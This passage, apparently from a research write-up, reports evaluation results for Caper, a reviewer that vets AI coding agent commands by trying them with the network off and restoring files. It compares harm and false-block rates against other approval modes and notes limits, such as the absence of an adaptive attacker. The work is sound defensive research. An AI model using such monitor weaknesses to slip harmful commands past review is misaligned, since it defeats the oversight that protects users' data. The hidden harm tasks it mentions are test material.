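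| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| No approval | 19.7 | 71.6 | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 35.3 | – |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Observing what a command did made Caper's reviewer stricter and more accurate, and only then could it tell most of the dangerous tasks from the harmless ones. With the full conversation but no record of effects, it let 17.6% of the hidden harm tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it had to predict the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

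Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and cost about two cents per task. Its developers designed the hidden harm tasks and ran each system only once on each task. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

Restoring files also can't bring back data that has left the computer, so Caper turns off the network while it tries out a command. An agent upgrading a library would need an exception for the sites that supply packages. Caper can still remove anything the command downloads from those sites into the workspace, but it can't take back data the command sends to them.
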